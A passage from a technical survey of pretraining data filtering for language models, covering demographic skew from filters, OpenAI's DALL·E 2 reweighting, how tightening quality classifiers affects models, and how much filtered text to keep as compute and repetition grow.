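Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, added word lists for genders and nationalities to cover such cases. They ran four filters on web sentences and examined the 72,659 that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It had flagged 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The slur list had flagged a smaller share of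 the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%).

The figures include only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so a higher rate doesn't show that a group loses more text, although Stranisci and colleagues read the higher rates as evidence that filters erase marginalised groups. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. For the first group, the word list flags 8 sentences and other filters flag another 2. For the second, the list flags 40 and other filters flag another 60. The list's rate among flagged sentences is 80% for the first group and 40% for the second, even though it flags five times as many sentences about the second. Comparing how much text each group loses requires pass rates over all sentences, as in the earlier audit.

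Of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, C4's list had flagged 99.3%, Dolma's classifier 8.1%, and HateBERT, another classifier, 0.4%. A region needed only 50 sentences to enter the analysis, so one kind of page could dominate a group.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which to remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, which one of the students wanted to keep as health information. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so 88.5% isn't an estimate for flagged text in general. It does suggest that many flags in disputed cases are mistakes, at least in the two students' judgment.

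### When a skew is a defect

Even a perfect filter can have unequal pass rates. If 10% of the sentences about one group are abusive and only 2% of those about another are, a filter that removes only the abuse will remove five times as large a share of the text about the first group. A gap in pass rates can come from the text, from the filter's mistakes or from both. *What Are They Filtering Out?* reports that, among Western women, the occupation harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, though it wasn't one of the most common occupations for that group. A developer who wants no pornography in the corpus may accept that result but still object to losing the medical pages that Dodge and colleagues found had been removed.

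Most audits report only the overall gap between groups, which isn't enough to tell the two causes apart. To do that, someone has to judge the removed documents by hand and compare error rates between groups. Dodge and colleagues did a little of this for "gay" and "lesbian", but without a comparison group.

There is a good case for giving some subjects less weight than they have on the web. Few people want a model that writes product pages 11.5% of the time, and the experiment with FineWeb-Edu's mix shows that changing the shares of subjects can itself improve a model. Lucy and colleagues add that some authors would rather not have their work in a training corpus, because of copyright or because nobody asked them. The unfiltered web is also a questionable standard of fairness. Dodge and colleagues estimated that US servers hosted 51.3% of C4's pages, while India, with one of the largest English-speaking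 populations, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the US.

Whether removing a subject improves a model depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixes and used the results to predict the best mix for each of two benchmarks. The predicted mix for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, raises science and technology from 4.1% of the corpus to 26.3% and cuts home and hobbies from 5.9% to 1.1%. The predicted mix for HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, cuts science and technology to 2.3% and raises home and hobbies to 16.5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier passes few pages about hobbies or fashion, and the model trained on its selection scored 56.0 on HellaSwag, against 57.5 for the model trained without any quality filter, a loss that a developer who tested only on exam questions would miss.

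Gururangan and colleagues conclude from the school newspapers that no corpus is truly general-purpose. They accept that some selection is inevitable and ask developers to document what they select and why. Dodge and colleagues recommend against word lists altogether. They predict that models trained without text from and about minorities will work badly for those groups. That is plausible, but counting removed documents can't confirm a claim about trained models.

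Audits can also miss how much a skew grows across a full pipeline, because they usually test one filter at a time. If a group's pass rate is 80% of the average at each of three steps, and the steps act independently, the group's share of the corpus falls by almost half. The share falls less when the filters reject mostly the same pages, because the first filter has already removed most of what the later ones would reject.

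### Separate thresholds and fixed shares

The simplest fix is to rank documents only against others in the same group and keep the same fraction of each group, as Apertus's developers did for languages. For a given amount of text, a single cutoff gives the highest mean score possible without repeating documents, so separate thresholds can only lower the mean or leave it unchanged. If the scores are accurate, a lower mean means worse text. Separate thresholds make sense when scores are less reliable for comparing documents across topics than within a topic. If a classifier scores every poem too low by the same amount, a separate threshold for poems cancels the error. But if sports pages really are worse than science pages, equal pass rates let in bad sports pages and remove good science pages.

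A developer can also choose each category's share of the training data first and then set the thresholds to match. Wettig and colleagues took the mix predicted to be best for MMLU and HellaSwag together and used the quality classifiers only to choose documents within each category. By topic alone, this mix is 25.5% science and technology, or about 7.7 billion of the 30 billion training tokens. The corpus has only 8.2 billion tokens on that topic, so 93% of them would have to pass the filter. Entertainment makes up 3.7% of the mix, so only about 7% of the corpus's entertainment tokens would pass.

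With this method, the average test score rose from 54.2 to 56.2 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 55.1 to 56.1 for DataComp-LM's. On HellaSwag, the FineWeb-Edu version rose from 56.0 to 62.5. Some of that gain is unsurprising because Wettig and colleagues had tuned the mix for HellaSwag, but scores also rose on six of the seven tests they hadn't tuned it for. They warn that the predicted mixes are based on small, noisy runs and may not carry over to larger models.

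*ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the corpus unchanged and adjusts the weights of whole topics during training. At first, it gives more weight to topics that the model predicts badly. Later it gives those topics less, on the theory that text that is still hard to predict is probably noise. In a test with a 124-million-parameter model, it did better than standard training on some language tasks and worse on others. If the method were used to correct skew from filtering, the second stage could make the skew worse, because a topic may also be hard to predict when a filter has left too little of it.

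### Reweighting after a filter: DALL·E 2

OpenAI encountered this problem in 2022 with DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from several hundred million captioned pictures. OpenAI set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, even though this meant removing many acceptable ones, and the filters removed about 5% of the data in total. OpenAI then trained two versions of an earlier model, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

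Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

The company gave more weight to some of the remaining images because it didn't want to restore the removed ones. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures from a collection that has equal numbers of each. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures are then of cats, and counting each remaining dog picture twice in training restores the balance.

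For real images, the groups don't have to be named in advance. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. An image's weight is the classifier's probability for "unfiltered" divided by its probability for "filtered". If these are 80% and 20%, the weight is 4.

Reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Filtering multiplies the probability of every kept image by the same factor, 1/Z, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight, Z, and correct nothing. A classifier that recognises only broad categories gives each image a weight of Z divided by its category's pass rate. In the example, Z is 0.375 and the pass rates are 0.25 for dogs and 0.5 for cats, so dogs get a weight of 1.5 and cats get 0.75, the required two-to-one ratio. OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier for this reason.

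After reweighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data, and "man" was 1% more frequent. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples of bias they had found. OpenAI aimed only to undo the filter's effect, so the original bias toward male chief executives would remain.

Reweighting can't restore the variety that filtering removes. Of every 100 animals in the example, 12.5 dogs survive. Counting each of them twice adds no new dogs, and it lowers the effective sample size of the filtered collection from 37.5 to 33.3. If a group has no survivors, reweighting can't give it any weight.

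Keyword counts can also miss a skew that affects only part of a group. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited another kind of image filter, which scores how well a picture matches its caption. According to Lucy and colleagues, the filter excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. The losses among older women and younger men could partly cancel out in a simple comparison of "woman" and "man".

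OpenAI loosened the filters for the next version of the model, DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

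## What happens when a quality filter is tightened

A stricter filter leaves less text. If one model trains on everything that passes a loose filter and another on everything that passes a strict one, the second may do worse because it trained on less text. To test the effect of strictness alone, researchers run the strict filter on a larger pool, so that both models train on the same amount of text.

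### Gao's experiment

In 2021, Gao tightened a quality filter on Common Crawl in six steps, from a level that discarded 41% of documents to one that discarded 93%. The filter used a classifier of the same kind as GPT-3's, with an open imitation of OpenAI's WebText as its reference set. Gao ran the filter at each level until it had produced 40 GB of text, which required roughly 70 GB of raw text at the loosest level and nearly 600 GB at the strictest. Gao then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these collections for the same number of steps and evaluated them on 13 tests.

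Average accuracy rose as the filter tightened, then fell. Results on some tests were close to guessing or too noisy to interpret, but most of the others showed the same rise and fall. On almost every test, the strictest filter was not the best. The turning point varied between tests. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical research, the drop was unusually sudden.

Gao suspected that the filter was discarding good text that didn't look like WebText. To check, Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from WebText-like pages and used it to measure the share of book-like text in each filtered collection. That share stayed about level as the filter tightened, until it was discarding around 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. A filter that selected good writing in general should have raised the share, since junk pages look nothing like books. Text resembling medical abstracts began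 to disappear even earlier. Both kinds of text declined before accuracy on the related tests did.

Gao used GPT-3's random threshold, which lets in a few low-scoring documents, instead of a hard cutoff. The decline happened anyway, and without a hard-cutoff version for comparison, it's impossible to tell whether the randomness delayed it.

Gao's error bars reflect the limited number of test questions but not the differences between training runs, which can be large. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, repeating each run with three random seeds. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs at 1 billion parameters was as high as two percentage points on most tests. A small dip on one test is therefore weak evidence. The disappearance of book-like text is firmer evidence, because measuring it doesn't involve training a language model.

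### Cutoffs between 10% and 20%

Later experiments mostly compared a few strict cutoffs. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens each, selected with the classifier they had trained on instructions and popular Reddit explanations. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) makes a similar comparison with 1-billion-parameter models in Chinese, German and French, using two reference sets. The smaller set contains exam questions and mostly human-written instructions and chats, and the larger one adds many AI-generated examples. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* compares two cutoffs in French and Spanish, using a classifier trained on many languages at once.

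| Experiment | Measure | Keep 10% | Keep 15% | Keep 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Score on 22 core tasks | 41.0 | 39.8 | 38.7 |
| English | Score on all 53 tasks | 21.4 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Three languages, larger reference set | Average rank (lower is better) | 8.85 | 9.44 | 11.97 |
| Three languages, smaller reference set | Average rank (lower is better) | 11.95 | 11.70 | 11.37 |
| French | Accuracy | 40.6% | 42.1% | not tested |
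| Spanish | Accuracy | 38.5% | 39.0% | not tested |

The strictest cutoff comes first in only two of the six rows. Some of the gaps are too small to trust. For example, changing the random sample used to train the classifier shifted French accuracy by 0.8 points, more than the whole difference between the Spanish cutoffs. The multilingual experiments also repeated some text in their longer runs, so they don't perfectly isolate the effect of strictness.

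The reference set made a bigger difference than the cutoff. When Li and colleagues kept 10% of documents but used OpenWebText2 as the reference set, the score on the core tasks was 34.7, lower than with any of the three cutoffs in the table. RefinedWeb, a similar corpus that no quality classifier had filtered, scored 36.9. Gao also used OpenWebText2 as the reference set, so two quite different experiments suggest that strict filtering with it does harm.

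A narrow reference set can do similar damage. One source in the multilingual experiment was a small set of exam questions whose German part came mostly from driving tests. When it was the only reference set, the resulting models ranked below those trained on unfiltered text.

### What an ideal classifier selects

The reason the reference set matters so much is visible in the formula for an ideal classifier. Let q(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set and p(x) its probability in the web corpus. The classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each source. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a document came from the reference set is

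s(x) = ½q(x) / (½q(x) + ½p(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The score rises with the ratio r, so ranking documents by score gives the same order as ranking them by r. For instance, a threshold of 0.9 keeps documents that are at least nine times as common in the reference set as on the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues use this result to show how the filtered corpus differs from the reference set. Substituting p = q/r into the formula for the filtered distribution gives

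f(x) = p(x) · 1[r(x) ≥ τ] / Z = q(x) · 1[r(x) ≥ τ] / (Z · r(x))

where τ is the threshold on the ratio. The filter removes the part of the reference set that falls below τ. Above τ, it keeps documents in the proportions they have on the web, not those they have in the reference set.

Suppose the web and the reference set contain four kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of web | Share of reference set | Ratio | Score | Share after a 10% cutoff |
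|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1% | 30% | 30 | 0.97 | 10% |
| Forum answers | 9% | 45% | 5 | 0.83 | 90% |
| News | 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0% |
| Shop pages | 50% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0% |

The filter removes all news, even though news makes up a fifth of the reference set, because news is even more common on the web. In the text that remains, forum answers outnumber explanations nine to one, compared with three to two in the reference set.

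Importance sampling, another way of selecting data, is meant to reproduce the reference set's proportions. It weights each web document by r, as the log-odds tilt does at a temperature of 1, so in this example it would return 30% explanations, 45% forum answers, 20% news and 5% shop pages.

Tightening the cutoff first moves the filtered corpus towards the reference set and then away from it. Suppose a trained network still gives a probability of 1% to each kind of page that the filter has removed. Counting only the four kinds of page, the KL divergence from the reference set to the model is 1.49 nats with no filter, 1.04 if the filter keeps 50% of the web, and 0.71 if it keeps 10%. If the filter keeps only the top 1%, which contains only explanations, the divergence rises to 2.04, which is worse than with no filter.

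### Better test scores, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues found this U-shape in real models. They filtered a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens using five reference sets and trained models with 350 million parameters, always keeping enough text to avoid repetition. They measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and loss on the reference set, which is how badly the model predicts that set's text.

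Accuracy generally rose as the filter tightened, except with a reference set of mathematical web pages, where it dipped at the strictest cutoffs, probably because the selected text was too specialised. But loss on the reference set fell and then rose again, except when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

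To explain why the two measures diverge, the researchers sorted one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by score. As the filter tightened, models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group resembled the ARC-Easy questions most closely. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top group alone improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, but fine-tuning it on the same number of tokens from all of KnowledgePile didn't. The cutoff thus discards part of the reference set along with most of the web, and the part it discards is less useful for ARC-Easy.

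When the reference set was OpenOrca, a large collection of AI-written answers to instructions, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better than models trained with a cutoff but scored lower on ARC-Easy. When the reference set was ARC-Easy, importance sampling did better on both measures. Copying a reference set closely therefore seems to help when the set is very similar to the test.

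Nait Saada and colleagues also argue that filtered text can be better than the reference set, even when there is plenty of reference text. They first used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus. They then treated that 20% as a new reference set, trained a classifier on it and selected the top 1%. A model trained on the 20% reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the 1% reached 53.8%. But the new reference set was loosely filtered web text, so the comparison may show little more than that a strict filter beat a looser one. It doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than carefully written text.

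The last test measures whether high-scoring text is cleaner in a general sense. In this test, one dataset counts as better "data-conditioned" than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second itself. With perfect training this couldn't happen, because the best way to predict a dataset would be to train on it. In practice, clean text may be easier to learn from.

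The test worked for artificial damage, which the researchers created by shuffling the words in some documents. Models trained on collections with less shuffling mostly did better, even on the more heavily shuffled collections. Quality scores produced no such ordering. When the researchers divided the web corpus into bands by score, models trained on average-scoring bands predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% did. The researchers suggest that the average bands may be more diverse. A filter that fails this test can still help models answer science questions, but the failure is evidence against treating its score as a measure of general cleanliness.

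### What raises the score

A classifier can learn any feature that separates its reference set from the web, whether or not the developer cares about it. Documents in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on it gave shorter documents higher scores. Removing short documents from the reference set didn't fix this. The bias disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues also trained the classifier on similarly short web pages.

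A page's style also affects its score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a large language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. Three classifiers of educational value, including FineWeb-Edu's, gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and the other two rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to the usual passing score of 3. In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

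Some of that increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can remove clutter or put a muddled explanation in order. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train language models on the two versions to find out whether the rewritten pages were more useful. But if the rewriting model followed its instructions, a page's score changed while its educational content stayed the same. Anyone who wants to get text into training corpora could exploit this.

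They traced part of the problem to the language-model ratings used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Students rated 100 pages using the same instructions, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a similar language model. The sample came from pages where rewriting had changed the score most, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

Some classifiers also give very high scores to exam questions. *Gaperon* hid 35 questions from popular benchmarks, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web documents, then ranked the whole set with four quality classifiers. The DataComp-LM classifier put every question from two of the three benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems), in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high. *Gaperon*'s own classifier, trained to judge general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, didn't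 noticeably favour them.

If such questions have already leaked onto the web, a filter that keeps only the top 5% makes them about 20 times as common in the training data, which is the largest increase possible with a 5% cutoff. A likely cause is the classifier's reference set, which contains instructions and explanations in much the same form as exam questions with worked solutions.

Most of the gains from a strict filter don't seem to come from leaked test questions, whose answers a model may have memorised. Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag from their filtered corpus and trained a model again. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag.

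*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* reports that 0.16% of English documents overlapped with its tests before filtering and 0.19% did after a 10% cutoff, which is far less than the tenfold increase that was possible. Removing these documents slightly lowered the results of the model trained on filtered text, but it still beat the model trained on unfiltered text. An overlap of a few words is a cruder sign of a leak than a complete question with its answer, so these rates are compatible with the result of the hidden-question test.

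Even without leaks, a reference set can bias selection towards text that resembles a test. The multilingual reference sets included questions from MMLU, which was also one of the tests. The language models never trained on those questions directly, but the classifiers used to filter their training text learned to give similar text high scores.

### Scoring errors, narrower text or less noise

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text rather than by finding text that resembles the reference set. Their U-shaped losses are better evidence against the resemblance explanation than for the removal explanation. If different classifiers were removing the same junk, their lowest-scoring documents should look alike. But in the paper's comparison, the bottom tenths chosen with different reference sets were quite different from one another, while the middle ranges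 were similar. Also, when tightening a filter from the top 20% to the top 1% improves accuracy, the filter must be discarding a lot of text that isn't noise.

Noise may also harm larger models less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that, with enough compute, sufficiently large models did better when trained on an unfiltered pool than on any of five filtered versions. Removing noise may therefore help a model with 350 million parameters more than a larger one that trains for longer.

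A narrower range of text explains the declines better. Gao observed this narrowing directly for books and medical abstracts. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) finds that the DataComp-LM classifier probably underweights code, and that adding separately selected code gave the best overall results. But narrowing can't account for all of a filter's effects. When Wettig and colleagues copied only the filters' mixes of subjects and formats, they recovered most of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier but only about a third of the gain from DataComp-LM's.

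Gao called the decline a regressional Goodhart effect, but ordinary random errors would only make a strict filter inefficient. The loss of books and medical text suggests instead that the errors affect whole types of document. If so, the Goodhart effect occurs because the filter narrows the range of text.

Whether tightening the filter produces a Goodhart effect depends on the developer's goal. With Li and colleagues' classifier, scores on their core tasks show no decline down to a 10% cutoff. But a tighter filter can start to make a model worse at predicting the full range of a reference set while its ARC-Easy accuracy is still rising. *Gaperon* reports a related conflict at full scale. Its models, trained on text chosen for linguistic quality, lagged behind similar models on benchmarks, but a language model judge tended to prefer the text they wrote. Those models differed from their competitors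 in many ways besides the filter, so we can't tell how much of either result was due to it.

### Why the best cutoff differs between studies

Model size may not explain why Gao's results disagree with those of Li and colleagues. Gao used 1.3 billion parameters and Li and colleagues used about 7 billion, but their experiments also differed in raw text, tests and reference sets. Nait Saada and colleagues kept all of these the same while varying model size and training length, and looked for the best cutoff in each case. After allowing for noise, they found no clear trend in the best cutoff. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so a difference could still appear at 7 billion.

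The evidence is stronger for the reference set. In the multilingual experiment, adding AI-generated examples to the reference set reversed the order of the three cutoffs, even though the models, languages and tests stayed the same. The two multilingual studies also reached different results, although both trained 1-billion-parameter models on text from the same web corpus and used the same type of classifier. The first found that 10% worked best with its larger reference set, averaged over three languages including French. The second, which enlarged the reference set further and trained the classifier on many languages together, found that 15% worked better than 10% in French.

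The choice of test can reverse the result even within a single experiment. With Li and colleagues' classifier, keeping 10% of the text scored more than a point higher than keeping 15% on the core tasks, but a tenth of a point lower on the full set of 53. In the French experiment, keeping 15% instead of 10% raised accuracy by five points on a test of regional knowledge but by less than one on MMLU. Gao warned that the best thresholds in the 2021 experiment probably wouldn't carry over to other tests, classifiers or datasets.

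## How much text to keep as compute grows

A developer who already filters all the available text can't offset a stricter threshold by filtering more. The stricter threshold leaves fewer distinct tokens, so training on a fixed number of tokens means repeating the same text more often.

One complete pass through the training text is an epoch. If Z is the kept share of tokens, then

number of epochs = training budget / (Z × pool size)

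Suppose the pool has 10 trillion tokens and the training budget is 5 trillion. A filter that keeps 50% of the pool leaves 5 trillion tokens, so training takes one epoch. Keeping 10% leaves 1 trillion tokens and training takes five epochs, while keeping 2% leaves 200 billion and training takes 25 epochs.

The true amount of repetition is often higher, because filtered text contains near copies. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) examined DCLM-Baseline, the corpus selected with the DataComp-LM classifier. Near copies made up 33% of a small version and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. A larger crawl therefore adds less new text than its token count suggests.

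### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how quickly text loses value when it is repeated. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens. Further epochs helped less and less, with little gain after about 16. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still cites the four-epoch result as the reference point for training with scarce text.

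They also fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

effective data = U · [1 + 15 · (1 − exp(−R/15))]

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The constant 15 comes from their experiments. For small R, repeated tokens count almost as much as fresh ones, but the total can never exceed 16U. For the three filters in the example, and for a budget ten times as large, the formula gives:

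| Kept | Epochs, 5 trillion budget | Effective data | Epochs, 50 trillion budget | Effective data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5.0 trillion | 10 | 38.8 trillion |
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 trillion | 50 | 15.4 trillion |
| 2% | 25 | 2.6 trillion | 250 | 3.2 trillion |

With the smaller budget, the 10% filter beats the 50% filter if its tokens are on average about 1.1 times as useful, and the 2% filter does if its tokens are 1.9 times as useful. With the larger budget, these figures rise to 2.5 and 12, so a threshold that suits a small run can be much too strict for a large one.

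This calculation treats quality as a simple multiplier. The formula also underestimates the harm of extreme repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it predicted too low a final loss for models that got worse partway through training, such as those trained for 44 epochs. They also fitted it to C4, which is already fairly clean, and treated every document as equally valuable.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) accounts for differences in quality, but for models that match images with captions. A popular filter kept 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. When the model trained on 128 million samples, repeating each kept pair about ten times, filtering improved average accuracy by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million samples, or 35 repetitions, the unfiltered pool gave better results. High-scoring pairs were more useful at first, but after four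 epochs they were less useful than lower-scoring pairs the model hadn't seen. The rate at which repeated data loses its usefulness doesn't carry over directly to text, because this kind of training compares each image with many captions, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size.

### Strict text ten times or loose text once

Fang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with language models. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens each. The training data was either one epoch of RefinedWeb, a web corpus cleaned with rules, or ten epochs of a tenth as much text from DCLM-Baseline, the top 10% of RefinedWeb by classifier score.

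They also varied weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks a model's parameters towards zero and so makes overfitting less likely. The scores for DCLM-Baseline, averaged over 22 tasks, were:

| Epochs | Distinct tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
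| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With increased weight decay, ten epochs of the strictly filtered text beat one epoch of RefinedWeb, but still did 2.7 points worse than a single epoch of equally good text. The better text also didn't stay useful through more repetitions. When Fang and colleagues measured how well models predicted C4, the returns from repeating DCLM-Baseline, RefinedWeb and C4 itself diminished in much the same way.

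The advantage can disappear when the filter leaves too little text for the size of the model. These runs used 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of compute when text is unlimited. Repeating DCLM-Baseline worked better with more tokens per parameter and worse with a larger model trained on the same number of tokens. Fang and colleagues expect that if text were much scarcer than compute, a few epochs of RefinedWeb would beat many epochs of DCLM-Baseline. Their main comparison doesn't test this, because it uses the more loosely filtered text for only one epoch.

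The ratio of tokens to parameters also explains why researchers disagree about whether large models tolerate repetition. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed repeated text from one subject with fresh web text. When they enlarged the model but not the training budget, the best number of epochs for the repeated text fell towards one. When they increased both in proportion, it rose slightly. The best number was about five for mathematics and lower for code, Wikipedia and medical text. They conclude that a small test run with the same ratio gives a cautious estimate of the best number for a large run. But the distinct text from the chosen subject never exceeded a tenth of the training budget, so these numbers may not apply to a whole corpus that a filter has shrunk.

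### German and Arabic

English has so much web text that a strict filter can still leave trillions of tokens. In most other languages, developers run out of text much sooner.

In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) filtered about 500 million German web documents with three classifiers, for coherence, information and educational value. The 5% of documents that passed all three contained 28 billion tokens. A 350-million-parameter model trained on them for 3.6 epochs, or about 100 billion tokens, averaged 39.2 on six tests. Training on the same number of tokens for one epoch gave 34.4 with randomly chosen documents and 36.5 with text filtered only for coherence.

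Repeating poorly selected text did not make up for the poor selection. A German corpus that another group had filtered scored 33.1 after 4.8 epochs, worse than random documents. The successful run was also in a favourable range, with fewer than four epochs and nearly 300 tokens per parameter. Aynetdinov and colleagues report that strict filtering keeps its advantage beyond seven epochs.

The results for Arabic in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* go the other way. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens. Their usual setting for Arabic kept 56% of the text. They tried keeping 20% and 10% instead, which meant repeating the text five and ten times:

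| Kept | Copies of the text | Accuracy, multilingual classifier | Accuracy, Arabic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | at most 2 | 37.6% | 37.1% |
| 20% | 5 | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 37.0% | 36.6% |

Both stricter cutoffs lowered accuracy by about half a point with both classifiers. That isn't much more than the 0.3-point change in Arabic results when Turki and colleagues trained the classifier on a different sample. The experiment also changed strictness and repetition together, so either could have caused the decline. But the experiment gives no reason to take a 10% cutoff that works for a language with plenty of text and apply it to one with much less.

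Small languages face a further risk because they have little text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which measures the damage from repeating a tenth of the training tokens, warns that developers could use such findings to justify harsher filtering. They might then remove useful text in a small language because it looks repetitive.

### Larger models do better with looser filters

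There can be reason to loosen a filter even when no text is repeated. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) compared filters without repeating any text. They scored web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10% or 30% of tokens, or on all of them.

Researchers measure training compute in arithmetic operations, which for a standard model come to about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. With 10²⁰ operations, keeping 3% worked best. At around 10²², the best share was 10%, and at 10²³ it was 30%. The last figure is a projection, since the runs behind the curves stopped at about 6 × 10²¹. Mizrahi and colleagues summarise the trend as

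best kept percentage = 0.00004 × (operations)^0.25

Doubling the kept share therefore takes 16 times as much compute. The formula gives a kept share of 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but a different curve may fit better near 100%.

They think this happens because a larger model can learn more from varied but noisy text. When they fixed the model's size and only trained it for longer, the best share of text to keep rose much more slowly. In Reflection AI's tests, the largest models also did best with more quality tiers than the smallest ones did.

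Repetition would add to this effect in a real training run. The top 10% of the pool contained only 630 billion tokens, and Mizrahi and colleagues put typical budgets for production models at over 15 trillion, so training on that subset alone would take about 24 epochs.

### Training on the whole crawl

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto study the limit of this trend by asking which dataset gives the lowest loss if a developer can make the model as large as necessary and train it for as long as it keeps improving.

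Nobody can afford that experiment on all of Common Crawl. They therefore drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token copy and filtered those, so each filter kept about the same share of a pool as it would of the full crawl. On the smallest pool, they compared five filters with no filter at all:

| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Requires at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
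| Removes documents with a lot of internal repetition | 45.3% |
| Requires a high score from an English classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb: these three and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb without duplicates, then a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They measured how well each model predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of AI-written texts. All three resemble filtered text more than a raw crawl, so these tests should, if anything, have favoured the models trained on filtered text.

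A 15-million-parameter model showed no sign that it would ever do better on the unfiltered pool than on the four looser filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool started behind but overtook all five filters as training continued, and it did so earlier for larger models. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool reached the lowest loss.

DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage in the smallest pool because it kept only 2.1% of the text, or 14 million tokens. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered pool and the looser filters still performed better.

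These findings are consistent with those of Fang and colleagues, who fixed the compute and trained on the more loosely filtered text for only one epoch. Here, training continues for as long as it helps. A strict filter can be better when compute is limited, even for a pool that eventually does best unfiltered.

### Adding junk on purpose

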